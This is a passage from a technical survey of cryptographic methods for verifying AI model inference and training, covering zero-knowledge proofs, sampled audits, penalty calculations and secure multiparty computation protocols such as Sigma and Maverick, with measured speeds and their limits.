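Doubling TinyLlama's window from 8 to 16 tokens added only 4% to the proving time, since most of the work depends on the weights. SLP can therefore pack several short requests into one proof. Proving twelve requests together took 182 seconds, compared with 99 for one. But all twelve share one random choice, so they count as one audit and don't provide the repetition that makes weak audits useful. If the same block were bad in every run, 37 independent audits of the 70B model would have a 50% chance of finding it, and 160 would have a 95% chance.

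SLP adds no random masks, so its proofs may leak information about the weights. It also assumes nobody knows the secret used to generate its set-up parameters. In the tests, the software generated these parameters locally, which is fine for measuring speed, but whoever ran it could have kept the secret and forged proofs. The researchers compared the integer version with the original only on TinyLlama, where the two chose the same token at about 85% of positions. They work for TrueOpen, which intends to use SLP in its network.

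### NanoZK's measurements and projections

*NanoZK* also proves each layer separately and uses a chain of hashes to link each layer's output to the next layer's input. Its proofs hide the weights and intermediate values from the verifier, but the provider still sees the prompt. The proofs need no secret set-up, and their security depends on elliptic curves. The table separates the measured times from the projections for GPT-2, whose width is 768.

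| Part of the model | Width | Proving time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 256 | 184 s | measured on one CPU |
| Feed-forward network | 768 | 6.3 s | measured on one CPU |
| Whole block | 128 | 94 s | measured on one CPU |
| Whole block | 768 | 68 s | projected for a GPU |
| 12 blocks in sequence | 768 | 14 min | projected for a GPU |

At a width of 256, a whole block needed more than the test machine's 64 GB of memory. The projections assume that a GPU would do the elliptic-curve work 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU.

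An auditor who can't check every layer could start with those that affect the output most. *NanoZK* ranks layers by Fisher information, which measures how much a model's predictions change when its weights change slightly. The top-ranked half of GPT-2's layers held 64.7% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random half. But the provider has the weights and can calculate the same ranking, so it could predict which layers the auditor will skip. *NanoZK* therefore treats the ranking as a way to save effort and says that full soundness requires checking every layer.

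### Random paths through a network

The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* needs no proof of any block. The provider simply reveals a few of its numbers, and the verifier recomputes them. Each number in a layer, called a neuron, is a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, usually passed through an activation function. The check follows one random path backwards:

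1. The provider commits to every number in the run with a Merkle tree. The weights have their own published commitment.
2. The verifier picks a random number in the output.
3. The provider reveals that number, all the numbers that feed into it and their weights, and the verifier repeats the calculation.
4. The verifier picks one of the numbers that fed into it and checks that one in the same way, until it reaches the prompt.

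For example, if the provider claims a value of 11 from the inputs 2 and 3 with weights 1 and 3, the verifier confirms that 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 11 and might then check where the input 3 came from.

The researchers first considered checking isolated neurons. But in their experiments, two models given the same prompt usually differed only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass. A path always includes the late layers and ends at a prompt that the provider can't change.

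According to the paper, the provider's extra work falls from minutes to milliseconds, while proofs are moderately larger than those of full proof systems. The method is faster because it replaces a cryptographic guarantee with a statistical assumption called trace separation: if two models give very different outputs for a prompt, their internal numbers also differ widely. The chance that a provider running another model goes undetected is at most the chance that this assumption fails plus the chance that the path test fails to detect such differences.

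Tests on Llama-2-7B and on ResNet-18, an image classifier, supported the assumption. When two models behaved very differently, the path test never accepted the wrong one. The researchers also tried to forge records that would pass, and every attempt failed. These tests provide little evidence about attacks the researchers didn't think of, and the theorem covers only a provider that runs a different model and reports its numbers honestly. The paper leaves protection against arbitrary cheating as an open problem for language models. The theorem also requires the two models' outputs to be far apart, so it may not cover a 4-bit copy that usually gives the same answers as the original.

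The verifier sees weights and internal numbers in the clear, so each check reveals a little more of a closed model. The researchers discuss ways to add zero knowledge but have not implemented them.

### Checking floating-point runs within a tolerance

FlashProve-Next, a November 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Song, samples the computation as SLP does but checks the floating-point run that produced the reply. While the model runs, the serving software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step. A background program later commits to the record and proves the sampled parts. For each sampled part, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and tests whether the recorded output is close enough. Because every check starts from recorded numbers, rounding errors don't accumulate from layer to layer.

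The definition of "close enough" matters because a fixed percentage tolerance would reject honest runs. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 64 and 128 come in steps of 0.5. A GPU therefore stores 100.2 as 100 and 99.3 as 99.5, and computes their difference as 0.5 instead of 0.9. Each stored number is off by only 0.2%, but the difference is off by 44%. Song's tolerance depends on the size of the numbers being summed. Here it would be about (100.2 + 99.3)/256, or 0.78, which covers the error of 0.4.

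The limits come from rounding contracts, which are published tables of how far each kind of operation may differ from the exact result in each number format. The provider commits to its contracts in advance, and a public cap stops it from choosing very loose ones. If a GPU's software exceeds its contract's limits, honest proofs fail, but no additional cheating goes undetected.

Song tested the tolerances on 392,928 blocks from honest runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, and none fell outside them. But PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, by default allows lower-precision partial sums in some long matrix products. With that setting on, 2,268 of 3,024 rows in one Qwen test exceeded the tolerance, by up to 31 times. A provider would have to find and switch off such settings before using the system.

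He also tested copies of Qwen3-0.6B with 8-bit weights. When he checked every matrix product, the bad blocks accounted for 68% of the computation. When he checked only the output of each layer, they accounted for 3.3%, because the tolerance for a whole layer has to be much wider. This difference is why the system records so many numbers.

The theorem tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, but Song's sampling formula suggests that a provider with that many errors would almost never pass on a single attempt. If 49% of the computation were bad, all 105 draws would miss the bad part with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³¹. If 1% were bad, they would all miss it about 35% of the time. A customer can therefore rely on the system to catch a provider that replaced most of the model, but not one that changed a small part of the run.

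The largest model with a full-strength proof is Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights. With 315 samples, a proof for 152 tokens took 3,878 seconds on a gaming GPU, about 1,009 times as long as the model's run. A newer version with 153 samples and an outside random number produced an 8 MiB proof in 570 seconds on a more powerful GPU, 103 times as long as the run. Song also proved a reply from Qwen3-4B with only six samples, and proved only some matrix products for the 30-billion-weight Qwen3.

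Surprisingly, proving a sample has a higher overhead than the 72-fold overhead of proving everything with FlashProve. The model is probably too small for sampling to help. A larger model needs the same number of samples, so the overhead should fall, but Song has only estimated this.

The system aims to hide the weights, the architecture, the system prompt and the hidden reasoning. This work is unfinished. The current version still uses a fixed, public rough shape for a dense model, and the zero-knowledge argument for the newer, faster prover is incomplete. Computer-checked proofs cover the counting argument behind the samples, but they assume that the actual circuits are correct.

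Song's method leaves the model's arithmetic unchanged, but a provider has to adopt his rule for choosing tokens, so his statement that the serving software runs unmodified is not entirely true. The rule slowed generation by 4 to 7% in his tests, and recording the numbers reduced throughput on Qwen3-4B by a further 1 to 13%.

### The cost of audits and the size of penalties

Proving a reply takes 103 times as much computing as generating it, so nobody would prove every reply. If the provider commits to every run and an auditor then asks for proofs of a random 1%, the provider's total computing is 1 + 0.01 × 103 = 2.03 times that of inference alone.

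Song's baseline understates the overhead of proving, because he timed the model while it answered a single request. On his gaming GPU, the same model produced 356 tokens a second for one request and 8,468 for 32 requests together, about 24 times as many. If that ratio also held for the 103-fold figure, a proof would take roughly 2,450 times as much computing as serving the reply in a batch. A provider willing to double its computing could then prove only about one reply in 2,450.

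Rare audits can still discourage cheating if someone can impose a penalty. Let g be the provider's gain from cheating on one reply, a the share of replies that the auditor checks, p the probability that a check catches the cheating, and F the penalty. Cheating costs the provider a·p·F per reply on average. A provider that cares only about its average profit will stay honest if

a·p·F > g, or F > g/(a·p).

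If a provider swaps the whole model under FlashProve-Next, p is practically 1, so at an audit rate of 1% the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain. If a cheaper model saves a tenth of a cent per reply, a fine of just over 10 cents for each bad reply that an audit finds would be enough. For SLP and a single bad block, p is 3/161, so the penalty has to be about 54 times the gain if the auditor checks every reply and about 5,400 times the gain if it checks 1% of them.

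The same condition applies when the penalty is a one-time loss, such as losing a contract. A provider that cheats on every reply sends 1/(a·p) replies on average before an audit catches it. The loss has to be larger than the g/(a·p) it has gained by then.

The rule works only if the provider can't predict which replies the auditor will pick, and if a refusal to deliver a proof counts as a failed audit. Without the second condition, a provider that didn't run the computation correctly could avoid the fine by withholding the proof. Someone must also be able to collect the fine, for instance from a deposit held by a contract. Honest providers will sometimes fail audits too. Song's target is at most one failed proof per million replies. At that limit, an honest service with a million replies a day and 1% audits would fail an audit about every 100 days. That hardly matters if the fine is 10 cents,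 but it does if the customer cancels the service.

Penalties suit the customer's problem best, because the provider gains little from each swapped reply and has to swap many to profit. A company that broke an agreement to slow its development might gain a lead worth billions from a few hidden runs. No realistic fine would be 100 times that amount, so a rival would have to demand proofs for nearly every run.

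## Secure multiparty computation and checks across two servers

A zero-knowledge proof hides the company's weights from the customer, but the company still reads the customer's prompt. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) can hide both. Hiding the prompt can also help with verification, because a server can't answer only the test questions honestly if it can't tell them from real ones.

### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

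Most of these protocols use additive secret sharing. To share the number 3 between two servers, the customer picks a random number, say 60, for server 1 and gives server 2 the number that brings the total to 3. In this example, the total is the remainder after dividing the sum by 101, so server 2 gets 44, because 60 + 44 = 104, which leaves a remainder of 3. Either share alone is a random number.

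The servers can add two shared numbers, or multiply a shared number by a public one, without exchanging messages, because each server works only on its own shares. To multiply a shared 3 by a public 7, server 1 multiplies its share, 60, by 7 and gets 16 modulo 101. Server 2 multiplies its share, 44, by 7 and gets 5. The new shares add up to 21.

To multiply two shared numbers x and y, the servers use a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. The servers receive shares of all three beforehand. Suppose x = 3, y = 4 and the triple is (2, 5, 10).

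1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. It sends both results to the other server.
2. Both servers now know d = x − a = 1 and e = y − b = −1. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and neither server knows them.
3. The product is xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e = 10 + 5 − 2 − 1 = 12. Each server calculates c + d·b + e·a with its own shares of a, b and c, and one of them also adds d·e.

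| | x | y | a | b | c | xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 60 | 81 | 70 | 17 | 31 | 78 |
| Server 2 | 44 | 24 | 33 | 89 | 80 | 35 |
| Sum, modulo 101 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 |

The servers can use each triple only once. If they used the same a for another number x′, they would see both x − a and x′ − a, and could work out the difference between x and x′.

### Why activation functions cost so much

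If the weights are public, each server multiplies its share of the text by the weight matrices without sending anything to the other server. If the weights are secret too, the servers need triples for whole matrices, but each matrix product still takes only one exchange of messages. Attention always needs triples because it multiplies two matrices that both depend on the prompt.

Activation functions are much harder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, but neither server can tell whether a shared number is negative. The shares 60 and 44 stand for 3, while 60 and 40 stand for 100, which represents −1 in this arithmetic, and Server 1 sees 60 in both cases. With ordinary secret sharing, the servers need several rounds of messages to test whether a number is negative without learning the answer. Softmax and normalisation need comparisons, exponentials and divisions, and the servers must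 also round after most multiplications.

A language model does this millions of times. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) counts 45 million activations and 131,072 softmax rows in one forward pass of Llama2-7B over 128 tokens. In the paper's tests, CrypTen, an earlier MPC framework, took 21.6 seconds and 8.3 GB of traffic to run BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights. Activations, softmax and normalisation accounted for 16.4 of those seconds and 6.8 GB of the traffic.

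### Function secret sharing

Sigma moves most of this work into a preparation phase. A simplified version uses a table of the function's values. A dealer trusted by both servers picks a random number r, shifts the table by r places, splits every entry into two random shares, and gives each server one share of every entry. Later, the servers reveal only x + r to each other, and each looks up its share at that position. If x is 3 and r is 20, both look at position 23, which holds their shares of the function's value at 3. One exchange replaces several rounds, and neither server learns x.

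Sigma works with numbers of about 50 bits, so a full table would have about 2⁵⁰ entries, which is far too large. Function secret sharing compresses the two tables into short keys. Each key hides the function, and the outputs of the two keys at the same point add up to the right value. Gupta and colleagues also reduce the table size for GELU, a common activation function. It differs from ReLU only near zero, so they need a table of just 256 entries for the difference.

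On BERT-base, this cut the time for the three kinds of function from 16.4 to 0.84 seconds, and their traffic from 6.8 to 0.53 GB. But the dealer has to produce a large amount of material that the servers can use only once. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) measured 146 GB of Sigma keys for one pass of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model over 64 tokens. The dealer also knows every r, so it can read the prompt if it colludes with one server. Sigma therefore relies on three parties, though the servers could replace the dealer by generating the keys together with another MPC protocol.

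### Current speeds

The times below are for one forward pass, which produces one new token, and exclude the preparation phase. All the protocols assume that both servers are semi-honest.

| System | Model and input | Network and GPUs | Time | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma | Llama2-7B, 128 tokens | 9.4 Gbps local network, one A6000 per server | 23.1 s | Gupta and colleagues |
| Sigma | Llama2-13B, 128 tokens | 9.4 Gbps local network, one A6000 per server | 37.6 s | Gupta and colleagues |
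| Sigma | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | local link, one RTX PRO 6000 per server | 10.9 s | Ma and colleagues |
| FuseFSS | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | local link, one RTX PRO 6000 per server | 8.9 s | Ma and colleagues |
| FuseFSS | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | local link, one RTX PRO 6000 per server | 10.6 s | Ma and colleagues |

FuseFSS is a compiler that replaces Sigma's hand-written protocols for individual functions. It describes each function as a set of intervals with a simple formula for each. One batch of comparisons and one lookup then give the servers shares of the formula that applies to the input, without revealing which interval the input is in. On BERT and GPT models with 128 tokens, Ma and colleagues report speedups of 1.24 to 1.50 times over Sigma and keys 20–24% smaller.

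The gain is smaller for larger models, at 1.22 times for LLaMA-7B with 64 tokens. One reason is probably that Sigma had already made activations, softmax and normalisation fast. They took only 5.2 of the 23.1 seconds in its Llama2-7B run, so removing them entirely would make the run only 1.3 times faster.

Distance between the servers matters more. Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds for BERT-base on their own machines, but projected 9.9 seconds over a 400 MB/s link with a 4-millisecond delay. Two organisations in different cities would probably have a slower connection than that.

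*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses no hired servers. The two parties are the customer, who has the prompt, and the company, which has the weights. The company computes the matrix products under homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and the two parties use MPC for the functions between those products. Switching between the two kinds of arithmetic adds a lot of overhead, so EncFormer packs two values into each slot of the encrypted data and chooses a layout that avoids rearranging the values between steps. It was on average 9.8, 2.1 and 1.3 times faster than three earlier hybrid systems on GPT2 and BERT models. It also assumes that both parties are semi-honest.

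Published speeds in this field are hard to compare. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems, which form 1,891 pairs. Only one pair had the same workload, accuracy, secrets, adversary and way of measuring resource use, and there one team had rebuilt the other's system. Among the 62 papers, the largest model with conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights.

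### Hiding the data without checking the model

A semi-honest protocol guarantees privacy but does not prove that the right model ran. If server 1 in the example reports 79 instead of 78, the customer adds 35, gets 13 instead of 12, and cannot detect the error. A company could also enter different weights from the ones it promised.

Maliciously secure protocols detect the altered share, commonly by authenticating the shares. The preparation phase creates a secret key, say 29, and gives each server a share of it. Every shared value also gets a shared tag equal to the value times the key. For the product 12, the tag is 12 × 29 = 348, which is 45 modulo 101. A server that changes 12 to 13 must also raise the tag by 29, to 74, but it doesn't know the key. Its chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 100 here and negligible with the much longer keys real systems use. The servers check the tags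 before they release the result, and an honest server stops if the check fails.

This protection used to make computation very slow. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, a maliciously secure system that uses function secret sharing. They report online speeds comparable to or better than those of several semi-honest systems on BERT and GPT-2, which are both very small models by current standards.

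Even with authenticated shares, no one can tell which weights the company entered. The servers would have to either use public weights or check the entered weights against the published model commitment inside the protocol, which means hashing billions of secret-shared numbers.

Only some people can rely on this protection. A party that runs one of the servers can trust the result because it knows that it was honest itself. A customer who runs neither server has to believe that at least one of them was honest. An outsider who receives the records later learns very little from them, because two colluding servers can combine their shares of the key to forge any tag. Colluding servers can also read the prompt and the weights.

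An older technique, MPC-in-the-head, produces proofs that outsiders can check. The prover simulates all the parties and commits to a record of what each one saw. The verifier then opens some of the records and looks for contradictions, while the unopened records keep the secrets hidden. With three simulated parties and two opened records, a cheating prover is caught only about one time in three, so reducing the chance of escape to 2⁻⁴⁰ takes 69 repetitions. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) mentions this method but describes its overhead as too high, and proposes a check with less overhead.

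### Logit fingerprints

Their idea is to hide test questions among the customer's own tokens. A logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next token. The researchers found that a model's logits for even three tokens identify it very precisely. Their check works as follows:

1. A trusted party runs the public model on many three-token sequences and publishes the logits.
2. The customer picks one of these sequences at random and inserts its tokens at random places in the prompt. Attention settings prevent the test tokens and the real ones from influencing each other.
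3. The servers run the model with MPC, so they can't see which tokens are the tests.
4. The customer compares the logits for the test tokens with the published ones.

Across batch sizes, the same model's logits differed by a total of at most 10.9. A single step of further training on one text changed them by at least 471, and using 8-bit weights changed them by at least 3,499. A threshold of 15 to 20 therefore separates the honest runs from every substitution the researchers tried.

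MPC hides the contents of the tokens but not their number, so a cheating provider can skip some positions. With a 128-token prompt and three test tokens, it would pass 97.7% of the time if it skipped one random position and about one time in eight if it skipped half the positions.

To prevent this, the customer also adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to every real token, and a small program trained to recognise the patterns checks the model's output at each position. A provider that skips a position has to guess its pattern. But the program is right only about 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and the customer requires a match at all 128 positions, an honest provider will pass only about 28% of the time. Allowing a few mismatches would let more honest runs pass, but a provider could then skip a few tokens.

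*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reports that this check, run with Sigma on Llama-2-7B, is about 15 times faster than the 2024 proof system zkLLM. One new token after a 128-token prompt took 22.1 seconds with the check and 369.7 seconds with zkLLM. A 100-token reply took 2,260 seconds with the check and 35,860 seconds with zkLLM.

The comparison favors the MPC method because the zkLLM figure counts a separate proof for each new token. If the prover instead covered the finished reply in one pass, the proof would take less than the 2,260 seconds, even at the slower zkLLM speed that Xia and colleagues measured, about 25 minutes for 2,048 tokens. MPC can't save time this way because the servers have to generate the reply one token at a time. MPC's remaining advantage is that the provider never sees the prompt.

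The reported time over a long-distance network is also doubtful. The researchers give 22.2 seconds for a 305 Mbps connection, only 0.1 seconds more than on a local network. Gupta and colleagues measured about 12 GB of traffic for a pass of this size, which would take minutes to send over that connection.

The method requires public weights, because the published logits must come from a known model. The customer holds one test sequence with its logits, the noise program, and the model's tables for turning words into numbers and back. For Llama-2-7B, these take up roughly 600 MB at two bytes per number. The guarantee is statistical and fails if all the servers collude. A third party can't check the result later, because anyone can copy the published logits into a false record.

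### Two servers that may both cheat

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that stays secure even if both servers are malicious, as long as they don't collude. Neither server learns anything about the prompt, and the customer can check the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights.

They report that the protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than Sigma and gives the servers no work beyond ordinary inference. If that ratio held for Sigma's Llama2-7B run, a pass would take about two seconds. Public weights probably account for much of the gain. The customer can split a vector into two shares, have each server multiply one share by the public matrix, and add the results. This needs no triples, and each server does the same arithmetic as for an unprotected request, although there are two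 servers to pay for.

With this protocol a customer can use Llama 2-70B with 179 MB of local storage, which would fit on a phone and is about a thousandth of the 140 GB the model needs. The model has 70 billion weights, far more than the 13 billion that Das and colleagues found to be the limit. The difference is partly because their review ended in July 2026, before the protocol appeared at the end of August, and partly because hiding only the prompt is easier than hiding the weights too.

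According to *Maverick*, the check requires that the party preparing the published information not collude with the server that does the computation. This assumption is reasonable if Meta prepares the information and an unrelated company hosts the model. If the same company did both, the customer would again have to trust the provider. Gupta, Katz and Miers promise verification to the customer, not to third parties.

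### Handing over only the matrix products

Maverick needs only one server. The server computes the matrix products, and the customer's computer does everything else, including softmax and activations. This saves work and lets the customer switch back to floating point after every product, so the integers never grow. In tests, perplexity differed from the original model's by at most 0.04% for the two Qwen models and by 0.2% for Llama 4.

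The customer still has to check each product y = Mx, where M is a public weight matrix. Freivalds' check saves no work for a single vector, because multiplying the random vector by M takes as much work as computing y. A random vector with only 100 non-zero entries would make the check quick, since the customer would read only 100 rows of M, but the check would miss a change to one entry of a 4,096-entry result almost 98% of the time.

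Maverick therefore encodes M in advance with an error-correcting code, which spreads a single error over many positions, as in FlashProve. The customer encodes the server's y in the same way and compares a few random positions with the encoded matrix. If a wrong entry changes a share δ of the encoded positions and the customer tests t of them, one round of the check accepts the error with probability at most

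(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(p − 1),

where p is the size of the number system. With δ = 0.2, t = 100 and a 31-bit p, this is less than one in a billion, and the customer can repeat the check to lower it further. The bound holds even against a server with unlimited computing power. Anyone can recompute the encoded matrix from the public weights, so nobody has to trust the party that prepared it.

The basic protocol's drawback is storage. Its encoded matrix has at least as many entries as the weights, and the developers call the customer's storage a key bottleneck. The other two designs need far less storage.

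When the customer wants only verification, the server sees the prompt, runs the model normally and streams the results of the matrix products. The customer's computer repeats the remaining steps and checks everything. Over a 1 Gb/s connection with the 400-billion-weight Llama 4 model, a laptop without a separate GPU reached 7 to 15 tokens a second, and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU reached 24 to 33. These speeds are usable for chat, and no proof system is nearly as fast for a single reply.

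The customer can also hide the prompt by adding a random mask to each vector before sending it. Removing the mask from the result would normally take another matrix product, so Maverick builds the masks from a few columns of a table that it prepares in advance. This mode needs an exchange of messages for every product, so it is practical only when the customer's machine is close to the server. The developers suggest using a trusted GPU that hands work to untrusted ones in the same data centre. If the trusted GPU runs inside a trusted execution environment, the customer must again trust the chip vendor.

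Unlike the other two designs, Maverick uses no secret key for checking. A customer could save the streamed results and give them to someone else, who could repeat the check with new random positions. That person would need the encoded weights and a record much larger than the reply. They would learn only that the model gives this answer. Showing that a particular company sent it would also require the company's signature.

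### Trusting institutions instead of a chip vendor

With Sigma, logit fingerprints or the two-server protocol, customers don't have to trust a chip vendor, but they do have to trust that certain organisations won't collude. A sceptic could reasonably argue that this is worse, because researchers can take a chip apart and publish its flaws, while two companies can share their data without leaving a trace. The server operators might also rent machines from the same cloud provider, run the same flawed software, or receive orders from the same government. The company that sells the service would probably choose both operators.

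The servers can be run by operators with opposing interests, such as two competing AI companies or two rival states, which have good reasons not to share their fragments with each other. With a maliciously secure protocol, an organisation that runs one of the servers has to trust only that server, whereas trusted hardware requires trust in the chip vendor. For example, the company that owns a model could run one server and its rival the other. The weights would stay secret because the company would never share its fragments, and the rival would know that the computation was correct because its own server took part. The servers would still have to check the weights against the published commitment.

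A customer who runs neither server is in a weaker position, because even competing operators may both profit from reading customers' prompts. Either operator can also stop the service by refusing to reply, and a rival may have a motive to do so.

The larger obstacle is speed. Maverick and the work of Gupta, Katz and Miers are fast partly because the weights are public, but a rival can run a public model itself. A company's secret model needs protection for the weights as well, as in Sigma. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project that current methods would take minutes to hours of computing per token, plus terabytes of traffic for the one-time set-up. Two rivals could manage that for an occasional test of a few tokens, but not for the millions of replies that a commercial model gives each day.

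## Proofs about how a model was trained

All the methods so far start from finished weights. A model commitment can tie an answer to those weights, but it doesn't show how the company produced them. A publisher may want to know whether a company trained on its books, and a regulator may want to know whether the company used more computing power than it reported. Answering either question would require a proof about the training run.

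### Why training is harder to prove than inference

In each training step, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. A number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The software then works backwards through the layers to find the gradients, which measure how each weight affects the loss. A rule called the optimiser uses them to adjust the weights slightly. A large run may repeat this 100,000 times.

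Each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, and the prover has to keep the gradients as well as the intermediate values. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that a prover allocated about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The step fit on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover handled one layer at a time. The weights also change after every step, so the trainer has to commit to them again each time, whereas a company serving a finished model commits once.

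A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trainer who picks the seed can bias the model even while running the algorithm correctly. Someone else therefore has to supply the seed, as with the sampling seed in inference.

Rounding also causes more trouble in training than in inference, where a provider can serve the integer version of a finished model. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a rounding difference in step 1 affects every later step. If a company trained in floating point and then proved an integer version of the run, the proof would be about different final weights from the ones the company trained.

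### Four claims about a training run

A company could try to prove any of these:

1. The trainer computed every step correctly. The weights after each step follow from the weights before it, the batch of data and the declared optimiser.
2. The trainer used only committed data. Every batch comes from a dataset whose Merkle root the trainer published before the run.
3. The run stayed under a compute limit, usually a maximum number of arithmetic operations.
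4. The final weights have some property, such as a low loss on a particular text.

None of these claims guarantees the others. A company can compute every training step correctly on pirated books, and it can include those books in the committed dataset because a Merkle root reveals nothing about the contents. A compute total covers one run, and the company may have done others. A low loss on some text shows nothing about the run, since the company could have copied the weights from a competitor.

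### Proving each step

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about 1,000 weights. The prover needed close to an hour for data-dependent preparation, then just under ten minutes for the proof. *zkDL* (2023) reported proofs for an eight-layer neural network with 10 million weights that took under a second per training step.

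*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which produces one short proof for a whole training run. The prover uses a GKR-style protocol to prove each step. It then makes a new proof that the latest step is correct and that the previous proof passes its check, so the last proof covers the whole run. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, the final proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the run was.

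Kaizen's total proving time still grows with the number of training steps. Each step took about 15 minutes to prove with a batch of 16 images. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 images, or 3,125 steps, would take about a month, and training normally requires many passes.

Work on language models has focused on fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few small matrices added to them. This suits proof systems because the prover can commit to the original weights once and reuse that commitment. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that the forward pass, backward pass and weight update were computed correctly. According to Xia and colleagues, proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one 80 GB A100, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A job with 1,000 steps would need about 34 to 69 hours of proving.

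*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about data. Its proof fails if the trainer uses a sample that the rules exclude, exceeds a quota, or skips or reorders an update. Xia and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs but don't give the model size. Both systems start from an existing model, and neither proves anything about how that model was trained.

Step-by-step proofs also reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public checking program contains it (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025). Inference proofs mostly avoid this problem.

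Tan and colleagues prove that the final model is close to the optimal one for its data, without proving the individual training steps. The computation needed for the proof therefore does not depend on the length of the training run, and the trainer gains little by choosing the seed. However, the method works only for convex problems, in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, and the loss of a language model is not convex.

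### zkLLMPoT and the final weights

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, prove a property of the released weights of a language model:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, normally the loss, and the range of values it will accept.
2. The trainer fixes the model's architecture and commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text and send it to the trainer.
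4. The trainer runs the model on the text once and proves that the committed weights give the claimed loss.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the loss is in the accepted range.

For example, if the model gave the next two tokens of the test text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss would be −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25, or about 2.08. A model that gave both tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The order of the steps matters because a trainer who saw the text first could train the model on it.

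The proof covers one forward pass, with no backward pass or optimiser, so the work of proving does not depend on the number of training steps. For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds on one A100. The proofs are 17 to 20 MiB, and checking one takes under half a second. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving takes 131 seconds.

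These times are estimates, not measurements of complete proofs. Liang and colleagues filled tensors of the right dimensions with synthetic numbers, timed each operation separately, and added up the times according to how many of each operation a model needs. For the non-linear functions, they partly interpolated between measured sizes. The synthetic numbers probably make little difference to the timing, because the prover's work depends mainly on the size of the tensors. But the experiments don't show that the integer version of a real model has nearly the same loss as the original.

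Liang and colleagues expect this difference to be small compared with the effects an auditor would look for. In an experiment they cite, further training on biomedical text reduced the loss per token from 1.32 to 0.99. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, which corresponds to a loss about 0.08 higher per token. That is about a quarter of the biomedical improvement, so an auditor would have to set the accepted range carefully.

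The zkLLMPoT paper calls its method more efficient than Kaizen after comparing their times, but Kaizen proves training, while zkLLMPoT proves an evaluation. zkLLM is a fairer comparison because it also proves a forward pass and ran on the same type of GPU. At 13 billion weights, zkLLM took 0.39 seconds per token, while zkLLMPoT would take an estimated 0.26 seconds per token on a text a quarter as long.

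A valid zkLLMPoT proof shows that the committed weights have a certain loss on a certain text. It does not show what data the trainer used, how many steps or how much compute it used, or whether it followed its declared method. A company could also produce a valid proof with stolen weights. The protocol can supply some indirect evidence about data, because a publisher could ask for the loss on a passage from one of its books. A very low loss suggests that the model memorised the passage, though possibly from websites that quote it rather than from the book. A high loss doesn't rule out that the book was in the training data.

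### A proposal for full-scale training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to check the pre-training of the largest models, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Like Song's system, it checks the floating-point run itself and proves only a sample:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
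2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six tensors per layer at every step. The trainer publishes the roots in a chain, so that it can't change an earlier entry later.
3. A device on the network cables between the machines hashes the traffic. Without it, a trainer could invent consistent records for a run that never took place.
4. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last entry of the chain and reveals the seed, which selects steps, layers and individual numbers.
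5. The trainer recomputes the selected parts from stored weights. It then proves, without revealing the numbers, that each one matches the published roots and follows from its inputs with the GPU's exact rounding.

For the last step, the trainer uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. Here the program only checks the training, which runs outside the proof. With 4,605 entries sampled from each matrix product, a product with 1% wrong entries would go undetected with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

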